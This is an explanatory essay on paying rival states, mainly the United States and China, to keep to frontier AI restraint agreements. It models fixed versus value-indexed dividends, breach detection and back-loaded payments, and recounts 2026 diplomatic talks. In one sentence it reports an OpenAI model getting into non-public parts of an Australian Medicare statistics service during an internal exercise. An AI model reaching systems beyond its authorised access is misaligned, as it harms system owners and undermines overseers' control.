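# Cooperation dividends that grow with AI's value: paying rival states to keep holding back

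## What is a cooperation dividend, and what has been agreed so far?

A cooperation dividend is a reward that a state receives for as long as an agreement to limit the development of artificial intelligence (AI) holds. These dividends are one suggested way to get rival states, especially the United States and China, to slow or pause work on the most capable systems (frontier AI) when no higher authority can enforce their agreement.

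AI becomes more valuable every year as chips improve and more firms and ministries find uses for it, so two rivals that agree to hold back have more and more to gain from cheating. A reward fixed at signing does not grow with that gain. If this goes on long enough, the gain from cheating exceeds the reward, and each side has a reason to break an agreement that originally suited both.

### The basic terms

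A restraint agreement is an agreement between states to slow, cap or pause the development of the most capable AI. The temptation at any date is what a state would gain immediately by breaking the agreement then. The cooperation dividend is how much more a state receives in each period if the agreement holds than if it collapses.

Two brothers inherit a young wood and agree to leave it standing. The younger lives beside it and could cut it all down in a weekend. The timber would earn him £5,000 in the first year and, because trees grow, £50,000 in the fifteenth. So the elder pays him £1,000 a year to leave the trees standing, and will stop paying for good if they are cut down. This is a fixed dividend, because the brothers set the amount in advance and it does not change with the value of the timber. With an indexed dividend, the elder would pay a share of that value. A tenth, for example,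 would be £500 in the first year and £5,000 in the fifteenth.

Whether the payments are enough depends on how the younger brother weighs later money against money now. Economists express this as a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that gives today's value of £1 received one period later. A man with a discount factor of 0.95 values next year's £1,000 at £950, and an endless run of such payments at about £19,000. He therefore leaves the wood alone in the first year, when the timber is worth £5,000, but fells it in the fifteenth, when it is worth £50,000. If he is instead paid a tenth of the timber's value each year, he leaves it alone in both years, because the future payments would be worth £9,500 in the first year and £95,000 in the fifteenth even if the trees stopped growing. A brother with debts and a discount factor of 0.5 fells the wood at once under either arrangement.

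An agreement is self-enforcing when each party gains more by keeping it than by breaking it, even with no outside authority to compel it. The brothers could go to court, but states that sign a restraint agreement mostly cannot, so they have to rely on incentives alone. The size of the dividend they need then depends on how fast the temptation to break the agreement grows and how patient each side is.

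The wood is an easier case than AI in two ways. Both rival states can develop AI, so each may have to pay the other while also being paid. And a state that exceeded the agreed limit might gain a lead its rival could no longer counter, in which case losing the dividend would matter little to it.

### What a state could share

Most writing about spreading the gains from AI goes under the name of benefit sharing, and most of it has nothing to do with restraint. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, sorted the options by the point in the production of AI at which the sharing happens:

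- Resources for building AI: computing power, data, skilled people, and information about training methods.
- Access to finished systems, whether through ordinary applications, through an API (a connection that lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the developer's machines), or through models that anyone can download.
- Financial proceeds, such as part of AI companies' profits or of the tax on them, which could reach other countries as cash, as equity or through a global development fund.

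The parties can make any of these fixed or indexed. A promise of $10 billion a year is fixed, while a percentage of profits is indexed. The right to use one named model loses value as newer models appear, but the right to use whichever model is newest keeps pace with the frontier. Chips are harder to classify, because better algorithms raise what a given chip can do while newer chips make it obsolete.

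Dennis and colleagues also distinguish three motives for sharing. The first is inclusive growth. Nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty, and the gains from AI may go mainly to rich countries and owners of capital unless somebody directs them elsewhere. The second is technological self-determination, because countries without an AI industry want some influence over the systems they will depend on. They describe both motives as altruistic. The third is geopolitical. Trump administration officials, for example, have argued for selling American AI abroad to counter adversaries' influence in emerging markets. A government could also make access conditional on following safety protocols, which is the only one of these aims that ties the reward to what the recipient does about AI risk.

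Who receives shared AI benefits depends largely on the motive for sharing them. Sharing to support growth or self-determination goes to low- and middle-income countries, few of which have a frontier programme to restrain. A dividend under a restraint agreement goes to a state that could otherwise compete at the frontier, which mainly meant the United States and China when the GovAI report came out. Asking American voters to enrich the country their government calls its chief competitor requires a different political case from asking them to help pay for clinics and power lines in a poor country.

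One of the report's general objections to benefit sharing is that markets may spread AI's gains widely without any special effort. That would be good news for a development programme, but it would weaken a dividend meant as an inducement, because anything the recipient would get anyway gives it no reason to comply. Chinese firms already publish strong, freely downloadable models, so the right to use a middling American model would add little to what Beijing has.

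The other objection is that powerful states might use shared benefits to coerce weaker ones into policies against their interests. Dennis and colleagues observe that the same leverage can look bad to someone who cares about self-determination and good to someone with geopolitical aims. A cooperation dividend is designed to create leverage, and it is easier to defend between two states of similar strength that have both agreed to the terms than between a large state and a small one.

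### Fairness, inducement and power

Sharing for fairness can be distinguished from sharing as an inducement by what happens to the payments if the recipient breaks the agreement. Payments meant to relieve poverty should continue, since the country's poor are as poor as before, but payments meant to secure restraint have to stop, because otherwise they give the recipient no reason to comply.

The best-known calls for benefit sharing are not inducements by that test, because the case for them does not depend on restraint by the recipients. The UN's AI advisory body argued for sharing on grounds of sustainable development and self-determination. OpenAI's charter opens with the principle of broadly distributed benefits, and Google DeepMind's mission statement refers to AI that benefits everyone.

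Proposals that do attach a condition differ in what they require. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" describes a coalition, probably led by the United States, whose members regulate AI at home and commit to keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading. Shared benefits compensate them for the burden of regulation. Members must act carefully, but this requirement can be much less strict than a pause.

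Another version would protect an American lead. Washington would give rival states narrow AI models useful mainly for defence, and the rivals would credibly commit to stop certain high-risk development and not to steal the weights of American models (the numbers that make up a trained system). The United States could then use its lead to work on safety. Here the reward does depend on restraint, but mainly the recipient's. A restraint agreement between Washington and Beijing would require both to hold back, so China could accept it more easily, but the United States would give up more.

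It also matters whether the payer shares benefits or power. Benefits in this narrower sense, such as better disaster forecasting or monitored use of a model that the payer can switch off, leave the balance of power between the two states roughly unchanged. Sharing power shifts that balance. It includes handing over military technology or unmonitored copies of the payer's best models, and granting control rights, meaning a real say in how the payer develops and uses its most advanced systems. The boundary is blurred, and money can also be a form of power, since a very large income that the payer cannot cancel gives the recipient resources that a rival must take into account.

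Ordinary benefits may be too little to secure the largest concessions. Suppose the United States wanted China to halt its own frontier programme. China would have to consider that the United States, once far ahead, could cancel the benefits and keep its lead, leaving China with little in return for the years of work it had given up. In a tense period, Chinese leaders might even consider striking American data centres before that could happen. A grant or a block of subscriptions would not remove this fear. A transfer that made China stronger might, but it would also put China in a better position to cheat.

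Indexing makes the problem harder because a dividend that begins as benefit sharing can turn into power sharing without any change to its terms. A tenth of AI's value is a benefit while AI remains one industry among many, but it would become a source of national strength if AI came to do much of the work in an economy.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China have no agreement to restrain frontier AI, only recent and limited talks. The current talks date from President Trump's visit to China in May 2026, when he and President Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua. American and Chinese officials then discussed AI alongside trade shortly before President Xi's state visit to Washington in September, according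 to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

The state visit produced two commitments, an AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that both governments announced them but described the dialogue differently. The White House called it a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026". China's State Council called it a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese announcement did not use it.

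The incident channel is the more concrete of the two commitments, but most of its terms are missing. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would tell the other. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that this was still unsettled, and that there was no word on who would staff the channel. The article also described a June case in which an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal exercise. The published terms do not make clear whether a similar intrusion into a Chinese system would call for a warning. The channel is for reporting accidents, so neither government would learn from it whether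 the other was training a larger model than it had promised.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the fullest account of the dialogue's agenda in a speech on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) added that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development. China's public summary did not list the work Bessent described, so the agenda so far reflects only the American account.

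It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. On 17 November the governments had still not announced a date for it, according to EconoTimes. Trump and Xi met two days later in Shenzhen, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Trump opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi asked for coordination against security risks. The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

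The result that drew the most attention came out a day later, when Bessent told CNBC in a television interview that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Bessent's account is the only basis for this understanding, and Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how it would work. Keeping it would also require little sacrifice, because it concerns who gives the order to attack and leaves both countries free to build whatever models they like. Bessent said it had "nothing to do with competition".

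In the AI competition, American policy has moved away from sharing. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. The best chip Chinese buyers can license is Nvidia's H200, a second-tier product, and Bessent said they were ordering few while China builds its own supply. In GovAI's terms, Washington is withholding resources, which could give it something to offer later. But if Bessent is right about the orders, that offer may already be worth less to Beijing than Washington supposes.

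The clearest restraint so far has come from companies. In September the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI each announced that they were slowing development, though Anthropic's Dario Amodei also warned that Chinese firms might pull ahead. Analysts interviewed for ABC News's *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) thought the US and Chinese governments were unlikely to cooperate substantially soon, because both treat AI as a field of economic and military rivalry.

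The September description of the dialogue mentions "benefits", which could include sharing the gains from AI. But neither that description nor the agenda Bessent set out in November includes an offer of revenue, equity, model access or joint research. Separately, under a "Board of Trade", the two governments have proposed tariff cuts on about $30 billion of imports in each direction, limited to goods that both regard as non-strategic. Trump and Xi may settle these cuts when they meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

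## Would states have to be paid to hold back?

A dividend is wasted if both states would hold back without it. Whether they would depends on how they weigh the danger of very advanced AI against the benefit of building it first, and researchers who have modelled the choice disagree about which is greater. A threat might also change a rival's mind more cheaply than a reward.

### Whether fear is enough

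*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that fear alone could make a moratorium worthwhile for each state. It models two states that could build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at virtually all economically relevant work. Each state chooses once whether to race or pause. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of what it builds. A state that wins after pausing keeps control.

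In the model, a safe win is worth 1. Losing to a safe winner is worth between 0, if the winner takes everything, and 1, if the loser does as well as the winner. A loss of control harms both states equally. C is the size of that harm relative to the value of a safe win, so if C is 2, the disaster is twice as bad as a safe win is good.

Suppose the winner takes everything, the two states are evenly matched, and both are fairly sure that superintelligence is possible. The paper's formulas then give two thresholds for C. If its rival is pausing, a state does better to pause too once C exceeds about 1.6. If its rival is racing, it should pause only if C exceeds about 8.9. Below about 1.6, both states race. Between the two thresholds, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, so each state's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

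A government that believed losing control could mean human extinction would presumably put C far above 9, and nobody would need to pay it to hold back. Sharing the prize already helps with less frightened governments. If the loser keeps 30% of the prize, the threshold for a mutual pause between equals falls from 1.6 to about 0.8, because coming second is less bad. More doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence has a similar effect.

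The model makes pausing look more attractive than a real freeze would be. In the model, the two paused states keep competing and one still wins the prize safely, whereas a restraint agreement would postpone the prize for both, perhaps for decades. The model also assumes that both states put the same value on C. Roussel and colleagues offer evidence that fear is rising, including a 2023 open letter with over 30,000 signatures, a poll in which 61% of Americans saw AI as a risk to humanity, and a declaration by 28 countries on catastrophic AI risks. But most of their evidence is Western, so we can infer little from it about how Chinese leaders see the danger.

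Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reach a similar conclusion by questioning the payoffs that advocates of racing assume. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as capable as the most competent humans in every cognitive field. On the advocates' view, each state gets a payoff of 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each state does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither raced than if both did.

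The numbers only rank the outcomes, and the dispute is about the 4 assigned to racing alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing raises several catastrophic risks for the winner too, and that building AGI first may not bring a decisive advantage, a lead so large that the rival can no longer respond. If this lowers the lone racer's payoff below 3, a state should hold back when its rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may make sense against a rival certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible, partly because each state can influence what the other does.

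Their list of risks also gives a government more than one reason to be afraid. It includes AI that escapes control, misuse of AI that works as intended, and preventive war, in which a state attacks its rival before the rival can finish building its AI. A government confident in its engineers might dismiss the first risk and still worry about war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

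### Why RAND expects acceleration

Abraham, Kavner and Moon are less optimistic in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND. Their model has two identical countries, exactly one of which will build AGI. Each chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that puts less effort into reducing risk. The country that builds AGI receives A, and the other receives a smaller amount, B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of building it. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a lower chance, x. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c, which represents dangers such as uncontrolled AI, new weapons and war.

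A country gains by accelerating against a restrained rival if

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c.

The left side is the extra chance of being first, multiplied by how much better it is to be first than second. RAND gives no values for these quantities, so suppose that A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3. The left side is then 16, and the outcome depends on whether the shared cost is above or below 16.

| Expected payoff to a country | Shared cost of 10 | Shared cost of 20 |
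|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates, its rival does not | 66 | 56 |
| Its rival accelerates, it does not | 34 | 24 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 40 |

With a cost of 10, each country accelerates whatever it expects the other to do, so each ends up with 50 when it could have had 60 if both had held back. With a cost of 20, each country does best by doing what its rival does, whether that is holding back or accelerating.

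In this model, no amount of fear would make a country hold back alone. Once its rival accelerates, it suffers the full shared harm anyway, so it does better to try to be first. Roussel and colleagues reach a different result because their paused state can still win, and if it does, there is no disaster. How much fear restrains states therefore depends partly on whether a cautious state could make the outcome safer without its rival's help. If the danger comes from whichever project is most reckless, RAND's assumption is closer to the truth.

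In a second version of the RAND model, the race runs over many rounds, with some chance of AGI arriving in each. Until it arrives, both countries earn interim returns from ordinary progress in AI, and a dividend would add to these. If each country must pick one pace and stick to it, and the shared cost is 10, then with a 10% chance of AGI per round, restraint has to earn a country about 0.7 more per round than accelerating alone. With a 50% chance, it has to earn 6 more. Without a dividend, restraint probably earns less than accelerating alone, because the faster country has better products to sell before AGI arrives.

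Abraham and colleagues conclude that incentives will keep favouring acceleration until countries can coordinate based on a shared understanding of the risks. Their algebra allows either outcome and they do not estimate the shared cost, so the conclusion rests on how governments and companies behave, and on forecasts that AI could be worth as much as $25.6 trillion a year worldwide. This evidence is better for judging AI's value than for judging how much leaders fear its risks. Still, President Trump's opposition to global AI rules at Shenzhen in November 2026 fits RAND's reading better than the more hopeful one.

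Even two frightened governments would each need inspections or some other evidence that the other was complying. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. In the example with a shared cost of 20, each side must be at least 80% sure. A dividend of 12 to each country, paid only if both hold back, would lower this to 50%. The governments could then hold back with less trust, but they would still need some evidence of compliance.

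### Threatening instead of paying

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will refuse any deal on "pacing", an agreed slowdown in frontier AI, that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle trade to bring China into a deal that binds both countries. Eighteen months earlier, in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025), they had proposed something closer to a reward.

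The United States would never have to carry out a threat that worked, whereas it would have to keep paying a reward for as long as the reward worked. If China refused a reward, the United States would keep its money, but if China defied a threat, the United States would have to either carry it out and share the damage or back down and lose credibility. McFaul (2026) warns in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China* that a sharp break with the Chinese economy would cost American firms over $1 trillion in sales in a decade. American exporters would bear much of the cost of a failed threat, while taxpayers or AI companies would probably pay for a successful reward.

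If China gives in to a threat, it keeps the trade it had before but has less freedom to develop AI. That gives it a reason to make itself less dependent before the next threat, as it is already doing with chips. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) argues that commercial ties had already defeated tariffs and other coercive trade tools. A reward, by contrast, can leave China better off than before the deal, with something to lose if the deal ends.

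A threat and a reward can overlap. If Washington would really cut trade after a breach, ordinary trade becomes part of China's dividend. But trade in soybeans and aircraft does not grow with AI's value, so a threat to stop it would weaken over time relative to the temptation to cheat, much as a fixed dividend would. A threat to withhold AI chips could grow with AI's value, as long as China still needed American chips.

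Washington would also have to be willing to relax its controls after China complied. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the Shenzhen summit left the disputes over chips and export controls unresolved. Early in December, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* placed American policy between deal-making with China and strict enforcement of the controls. If Washington enforced them as strictly as it could regardless of what China did, it could not threaten further chip restrictions, but it could still offer to lift some as a reward.

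Chinese suspicion is another obstacle. In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, Thorbecke (2026) reports that a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster has warned that safety talks could become another way to contain the country's technological rise. A trade threat would seem to confirm that suspicion. Thorbecke wants AI safety kept out of economic bargaining, which would rule out most dividends as well as threats.

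### Where a dividend adds something

A dividend could matter where one government takes the danger less seriously than the other. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* notes that a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States appear sceptical about large language models, the approach behind today's leading systems. The payment needed to win over a sceptical government depends on what it doubts. A government that expects these models to fall short of superintelligence sees little danger in them but also little to gain, so it might accept a modest payment for the ordinary business it gives up. A government that expects superintelligence and trusts its own engineers to control it would want far more.

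A dividend is also useful where both governments see the danger but each wants the prize for itself. This is the case in the RAND example with a shared cost of 10, where each country gains 6 by accelerating while its rival holds back. Between equals, a payment from one to the other cannot solve this problem. If the first pays the second 7, the second has a reason to hold back, but the first now gains 13 by accelerating. Each needs more than 6 from another source, so the agreement itself has to create value that neither would have without it.

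A simple payment works better when one state is well ahead. Suppose that in Roussel and colleagues' model, the leader has an 88% chance of winning if both states make the same choice, and the winner takes everything. The leader will match a pause however small the danger, since it expects to win anyway. The laggard has only a 12% chance under a mutual pause and will race unless C is above about 3.6.

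If C is 2, the laggard expects 0.21 from racing while the leader pauses, and 0.12 from pausing too. A payment of 0.09, or 9% of the value of a safe win, would make up the difference. The leader would gain by paying, because it expects 0.51 if it pauses while the laggard races, but 0.79 after the payment if both pause. If a believable penalty of the same size for racing replaced the payment, the leader would expect 0.88.

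This arithmetic holds only if the laggard would trade its chance of winning for money or something like it. If Goldstein and Salib are right that China will not accept being permanently second, it may refuse any payment, however large, that leaves it behind, and insist on terms that let it catch up.

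## How fast must the dividend grow?

In the last example, a payment worth 9% of a safe win was enough to hold back the laggard, but the laggard chose only once. Under a restraint agreement, each state chooses again every year, and AI is worth more each time.

### Why a fixed dividend fails

A small model with invented numbers makes the problem exact. Let V be the yearly value of AI, and let it grow by a factor g each year. A state that breaks the agreement gains aV once, on top of that year's dividend, and never receives a dividend again. With a discount factor of δ, it keeps the agreement if

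aV ≤ δD₁ + δ²D₂ + δ³D₃ + …

where D₁ is next year's dividend, D₂ the one after, and so on, with one more factor of δ for each year of waiting. This year's dividend does not appear, because the state receives it either way.

If the dividend is a fixed amount D, the right side adds up to δD/(1−δ), which is the same every year, while the left side grows with V. Raising D delays the year in which the temptation exceeds the dividend, but can't prevent it if V keeps growing.

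Suppose V starts at 100 and grows by half each year, so g is 1.5. Let a be 0.6 and δ be 0.5. If the dividend is fixed at 80 a year, all the later payments together are worth 80 today. That covers the temptation of 60 in year 0 but not the temptation of 90 in year 1.

| Year | Value of AI | Temptation | Worth of later payments, fixed 80 a year | Worth of later payments, 20% of V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
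| 0 | 100 | 60 | 80 | 60 |
| 1 | 150 | 90 | 80 | 90 |
| 2 | 225 | 135 | 80 | 135 |
| 3 | 338 | 203 | 80 | 203 |

The fixed dividend may fail even in the years when it looks large enough. With a much bigger dividend of 500 a year, the later payments are worth 500, and the temptation first exceeds that in year 6, when it reaches 683. Both states can work this out at signing. In year 5, each knows that the agreement will end the next year whatever it does, so it has no later dividends to lose and breaks the agreement then. Each therefore has the same reason to break it in year 4, and in every year before that back to year 0, so the agreement never starts.

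This unravelling depends on two conditions. First, both states must know a date by which the agreement is certain to fail. If they think AI's value may level off before the temptation overtakes the dividend, they have some reason to keep holding back. Second, racing must be the best choice in any single year whatever the rival does, as in RAND's model with a shared cost of 10. With a shared cost of 20, each state prefers to hold back if its rival does, so they could keep to the agreement in its last year without any later payment.

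A dividend that grows, but more slowly than AI's value, has the same weakness. If the 80 a year rises by 20% annually, the later payments are worth 120 in year 0, twice the temptation. They still slightly exceed it in year 3, at 207 against 203, but in year 4 they are worth 249 and the temptation is 304.

### What an indexed dividend has to pay

Now let the dividend be a share s of AI's value. Next year's payment is sgV, the one after is sg²V, and their total worth today is sV × δg/(1−δg), provided that δg is below 1. V appears on both sides of the inequality and cancels, which leaves

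s ≥ a(1−δg)/(δg).

With the numbers above, δg is 0.75 and the share must be at least 20%. At 20%, the first payment is only 20, a quarter of the fixed dividend, but the share is just enough to sustain the agreement every year. A share that is large enough in one year stays large enough as long as growth, patience and the relative gain from cheating do not change.

If δg is 1 or more, the discounted later payments have no finite total, so any share, however small, would seem to be enough. With 50% growth, this happens for any state with a discount factor of at least two-thirds, which does not require much patience. The formula is not a reliable guide in these cases because it assumes that growth lasts forever.

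*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds a similar cancellation in a model with no dividend. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to improve their AI. A firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of disaster that would end their profits for good. Pacing means both advance only as fast as safety research.

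If the risk is not too high, the firms can sustain pacing forever exactly when, at every level of capability, pacing is worth more to each of them than a permanent race. When profits grow exponentially, this condition no longer depends on the level of capability, just as V cancels out above. Pacing then requires the risk of disaster to be at least as large as the profit growth that the firms give up by slowing down. The firms need no side payment because their ordinary profits keep rising while they pace, so the reward for restraint already grows with AI's value. Fudenberg and Koh think that their results might also apply to the United States and China.

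### When the share becomes unaffordable

The 20% figure assumes that only cheating can end the agreement. Suppose it also has a one-in-three chance each year of ending for some other reason, such as a war or a new government that withdraws. A payment due next year then arrives only two times in three, which lowers the effective discount factor from 0.5 to a third and raises the required share from 20% to 60%. If both states face the same temptation, they need 120% of V between them, and if V is all there is to share, no division will satisfy both.

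That ceiling is strictest for money. Two states can use the same AI model at the same time, so their combined benefit from access can exceed what either could get by dividing the revenue.

Slow detection raises the required share nearly as much. In the basic case, the dividend stops a year after the breach. If the breach stays secret for one more year, the cheat collects another year's gain from cheating and another dividend, and the share needed to prevent this is about 47%. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can hide their progress until they release an AI model. A longer delay makes pacing harder to sustain because the cheat builds a bigger lead before its rival reacts. Over a middle range of risk, firms can sustain pacing only if the delay is no longer than some maximum. The delay stops mattering only when the risk is high enough for a firm to prefer pacing even against a rival that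 races.

So far the cheat gains once. A breakout might also win a lasting share of AI's value, b, in every later year, for example by securing markets or military advantages that the rival cannot win back. The required share becomes

s ≥ b + a(1−δg)/(δg).

The dividend has to rise point for point with the lasting gain from a breakout. If a breakout wins 30% of V for good, each state needs 50% of V to stay in the agreement, so the two together need all of it. If the gain is more than 30%, V cannot cover both shares. A decisive advantage would win far more than 30%, so an agreement facing one cannot rely on a dividend alone.

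Fear of AI reduces the dividend each state needs. If b is 40%, each state needs 60% of V, so the pair needs 120%, which is more than all of V. Suppose a breakout also has a one-in-five chance of causing a disaster that leaves the state that breaks out with nothing. The breakout is then worth a fifth less, so each state needs only 48% and the pair needs 96%. Because that is less than all of V, a dividend combined with a shared fear can sustain an agreement that neither would sustain alone.

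| Circumstances | Share each state needs | Both together |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating brings one gain and ends the dividend | 20% | 40% |
| The breach stays secret for one more year | 47% | 93% |
| A breakout wins 30% of V for good | 50% | 100% |
| A breakout wins 40% of V for good, with a one-in-five risk of disaster | 48% | 96% |
| A breakout wins 40% of V for good, with no risk | 60% | 120% |
| One-in-three yearly chance that the agreement ends anyway | 60% | 120% |

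### When growth helps

As AI's value grows, a fixed dividend eventually becomes too small to keep a state holding back, but an indexed dividend can be a smaller share of that value. With a at 0.6 and δ at 0.5, a state needs a dividend of 60% of V if AI's value is constant, 40% if it grows by 20% a year, and 20% if it grows by 50% a year. The required share falls because faster growth increases the future dividends a state would lose by cheating early.

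Economists have studied the same trade-off among firms that keep prices high without a written contract. Each firm could undercut the others and take their customers, but the price war that followed would cost it later profits. *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1986) found that the temptation to undercut is often greatest when demand is high. In the model, demand this year doesn't help predict demand next year. The gain from undercutting therefore rises in a boom, while the expected loss from a price war stays at its average level.

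A sudden advance in AI could have this effect on a restraint agreement. Suppose a breakthrough brings next year's value forward, so that V is 150 in both year 0 and year 1 and then grows as before. The temptation in year 0 rises from 60 to 90, but the later payments under a 20% share are still worth 60. The agreement would need a 30% share to survive that year.

In Rotemberg and Saloner's model, firms keep colluding during a boom by lowering their prices, which leaves less to gain by undercutting. Rotemberg and Saloner argue that cement prices and the behaviour of American railroads in the 1880s and car makers in the 1950s fit this pattern. Two states could similarly loosen the limit on AI development for a time, so that each could legally take part of what it would otherwise cheat to get. This would preserve the agreement, but with less restraint.

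The result changes if firms can predict whether demand will rise or fall. In *The Impact of Cyclical Demand Movements on Collusive Behavior*, Haltiwanger and Harrington (1991) let expectations about future demand move with the business cycle. The gain from cheating is still greatest in a boom, but firms find it hardest to collude in a recession, when a price war would cost them little future profit. At the same level of demand, they charge less when demand is falling than when it is rising. *Collusion Over the Business Cycle* reconciles the two results by treating Rotemberg and Saloner's booms as temporary shocks within longer phases of fast or slow growth. High demand supports collusion if firms expect fast growth to continue, but undermines it if they expect a reversal.

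An indexed dividend is in danger when the states come to believe that AI's growth is ending. If V stops growing at 759, its level in year 5, a 20% share makes the later payments worth only 152, while the temptation is 456. If both states can foresee that year, the agreement fails from the start, just as it does with a fixed dividend. For the agreement to hold after growth stops, each state's share must be at least 60%, given a discount factor of 0.5.

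More patient states would need far less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a share of about 7% is enough even after growth stops. A fixed dividend could also work for them if growth stops in year 5, but each state would have to receive about 51 a year from the beginning, which is half of V in year 0. The 7% share starts at 7 and reaches 51 only when AI is worth 759. But patience does not help much if the relationship is fragile. With the one-in-three yearly chance that the agreement ends anyway, the same states need 40% each.

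Growth may also help less in practice than in the formula. In *Collusion in Growing and Shrinking Markets*, Brandts describes a laboratory experiment in which pairs of participants acted as competing firms. Theory predicted more collusion when demand was growing, but the pairs colluded significantly more when it was shrinking. The proposed explanation is that the prospect of rapidly vanishing profits disciplined them. Governments may think further ahead than people setting prices in a laboratory, but the result still counts against relying on growth to hold an agreement together.

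Growth can also attract a new competitor, which can undo collusion that growth alone would have supported (Vasconcelos 2008, *Sustaining Collusion in Growing Markets*). If a third country's developers could reach the frontier while the United States and China held back, both countries would expect less from the agreement in later years. A dividend set as a percentage of their AI income would then be worth less than the growth of the whole industry suggested.

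### Paying more later

A state deciding whether to cheat considers only the payments still to come. An agreement can therefore deter more cheating for the same money by paying less at first and more later, which economists call back-loading. *The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (Ray 2002) shows that this pattern arises under quite general conditions when one party can break the agreement.

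In Ray's model, a "principal" deals repeatedly with an "agent". The principal always honours the current agreement but can refuse to make a new one, while the agent can take what the current agreement offers and then default. In every efficient agreement where the risk of default matters, the terms eventually become the best the agent could ever have obtained, however weak its initial bargaining position. A promised payment deters default in every period until it is made, but not afterwards.

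One of his examples is a worker who can take the wage and shirk. If the employer has more bargaining power, the worker initially puts in longer and longer hours for a wage that barely makes up for the effort. Later the wage jumps and the worker receives all the gains from the job. In another example, a lender starts with small loans and makes larger ones as the relationship continues, because the borrower then has more to lose by defaulting.

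An indexed dividend is already back-loaded, since a constant share of a growing total pays most of its money late. The parties could back-load it further by paying nothing in years 1 and 2 and about 36% of V from year 3 onwards, instead of 20% every year. At year 0, both plans are worth 60, just enough to match the temptation. By year 2, the temptation has grown to 135. The constant share is then worth exactly 135, while the back-loaded plan is worth 240. From then on, the agreement could survive a one-year halt in growth under the back-loaded plan, but not under the constant share.

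Ray's result also shows where back-loading could fail between rival states. It assumes that the payer keeps to the current terms, but the later the payments fall due, the more the payer saves by cancelling them. It also requires that a larger payment never add more to what the recipient gets by defaulting than to what it gets by staying. Cash payments that stop at a breach could meet that condition, but advanced chips might not, because the recipient keeps them. A government that doubts it will be in office in year 3 may also care little about payments due then. Ray notes that when parties differ in patience, efficient agreements tend to reward the less patient one earlier, which works against back-loading.

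### Less time to answer a breach

Even if a dividend keeps pace with the temptation to cheat, a state has to discover a breach soon enough to respond. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, argues that this becomes harder during a pause, because chips and data centres keep accumulating while AI models stop improving. A state that starts cheating late in the pause has more computing power to use.

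The model has a leader and a follower six months behind. Most of the follower's progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and these run out as the gap closes, so the follower would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped. If both pause while their computing power doubles every six months, the gap between their AI models stays the same, but the time needed to close it shrinks. A follower that starts cheating after one year catches up in 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years catches up in 5.7 months. The leader has to find the breach and restart within that time.

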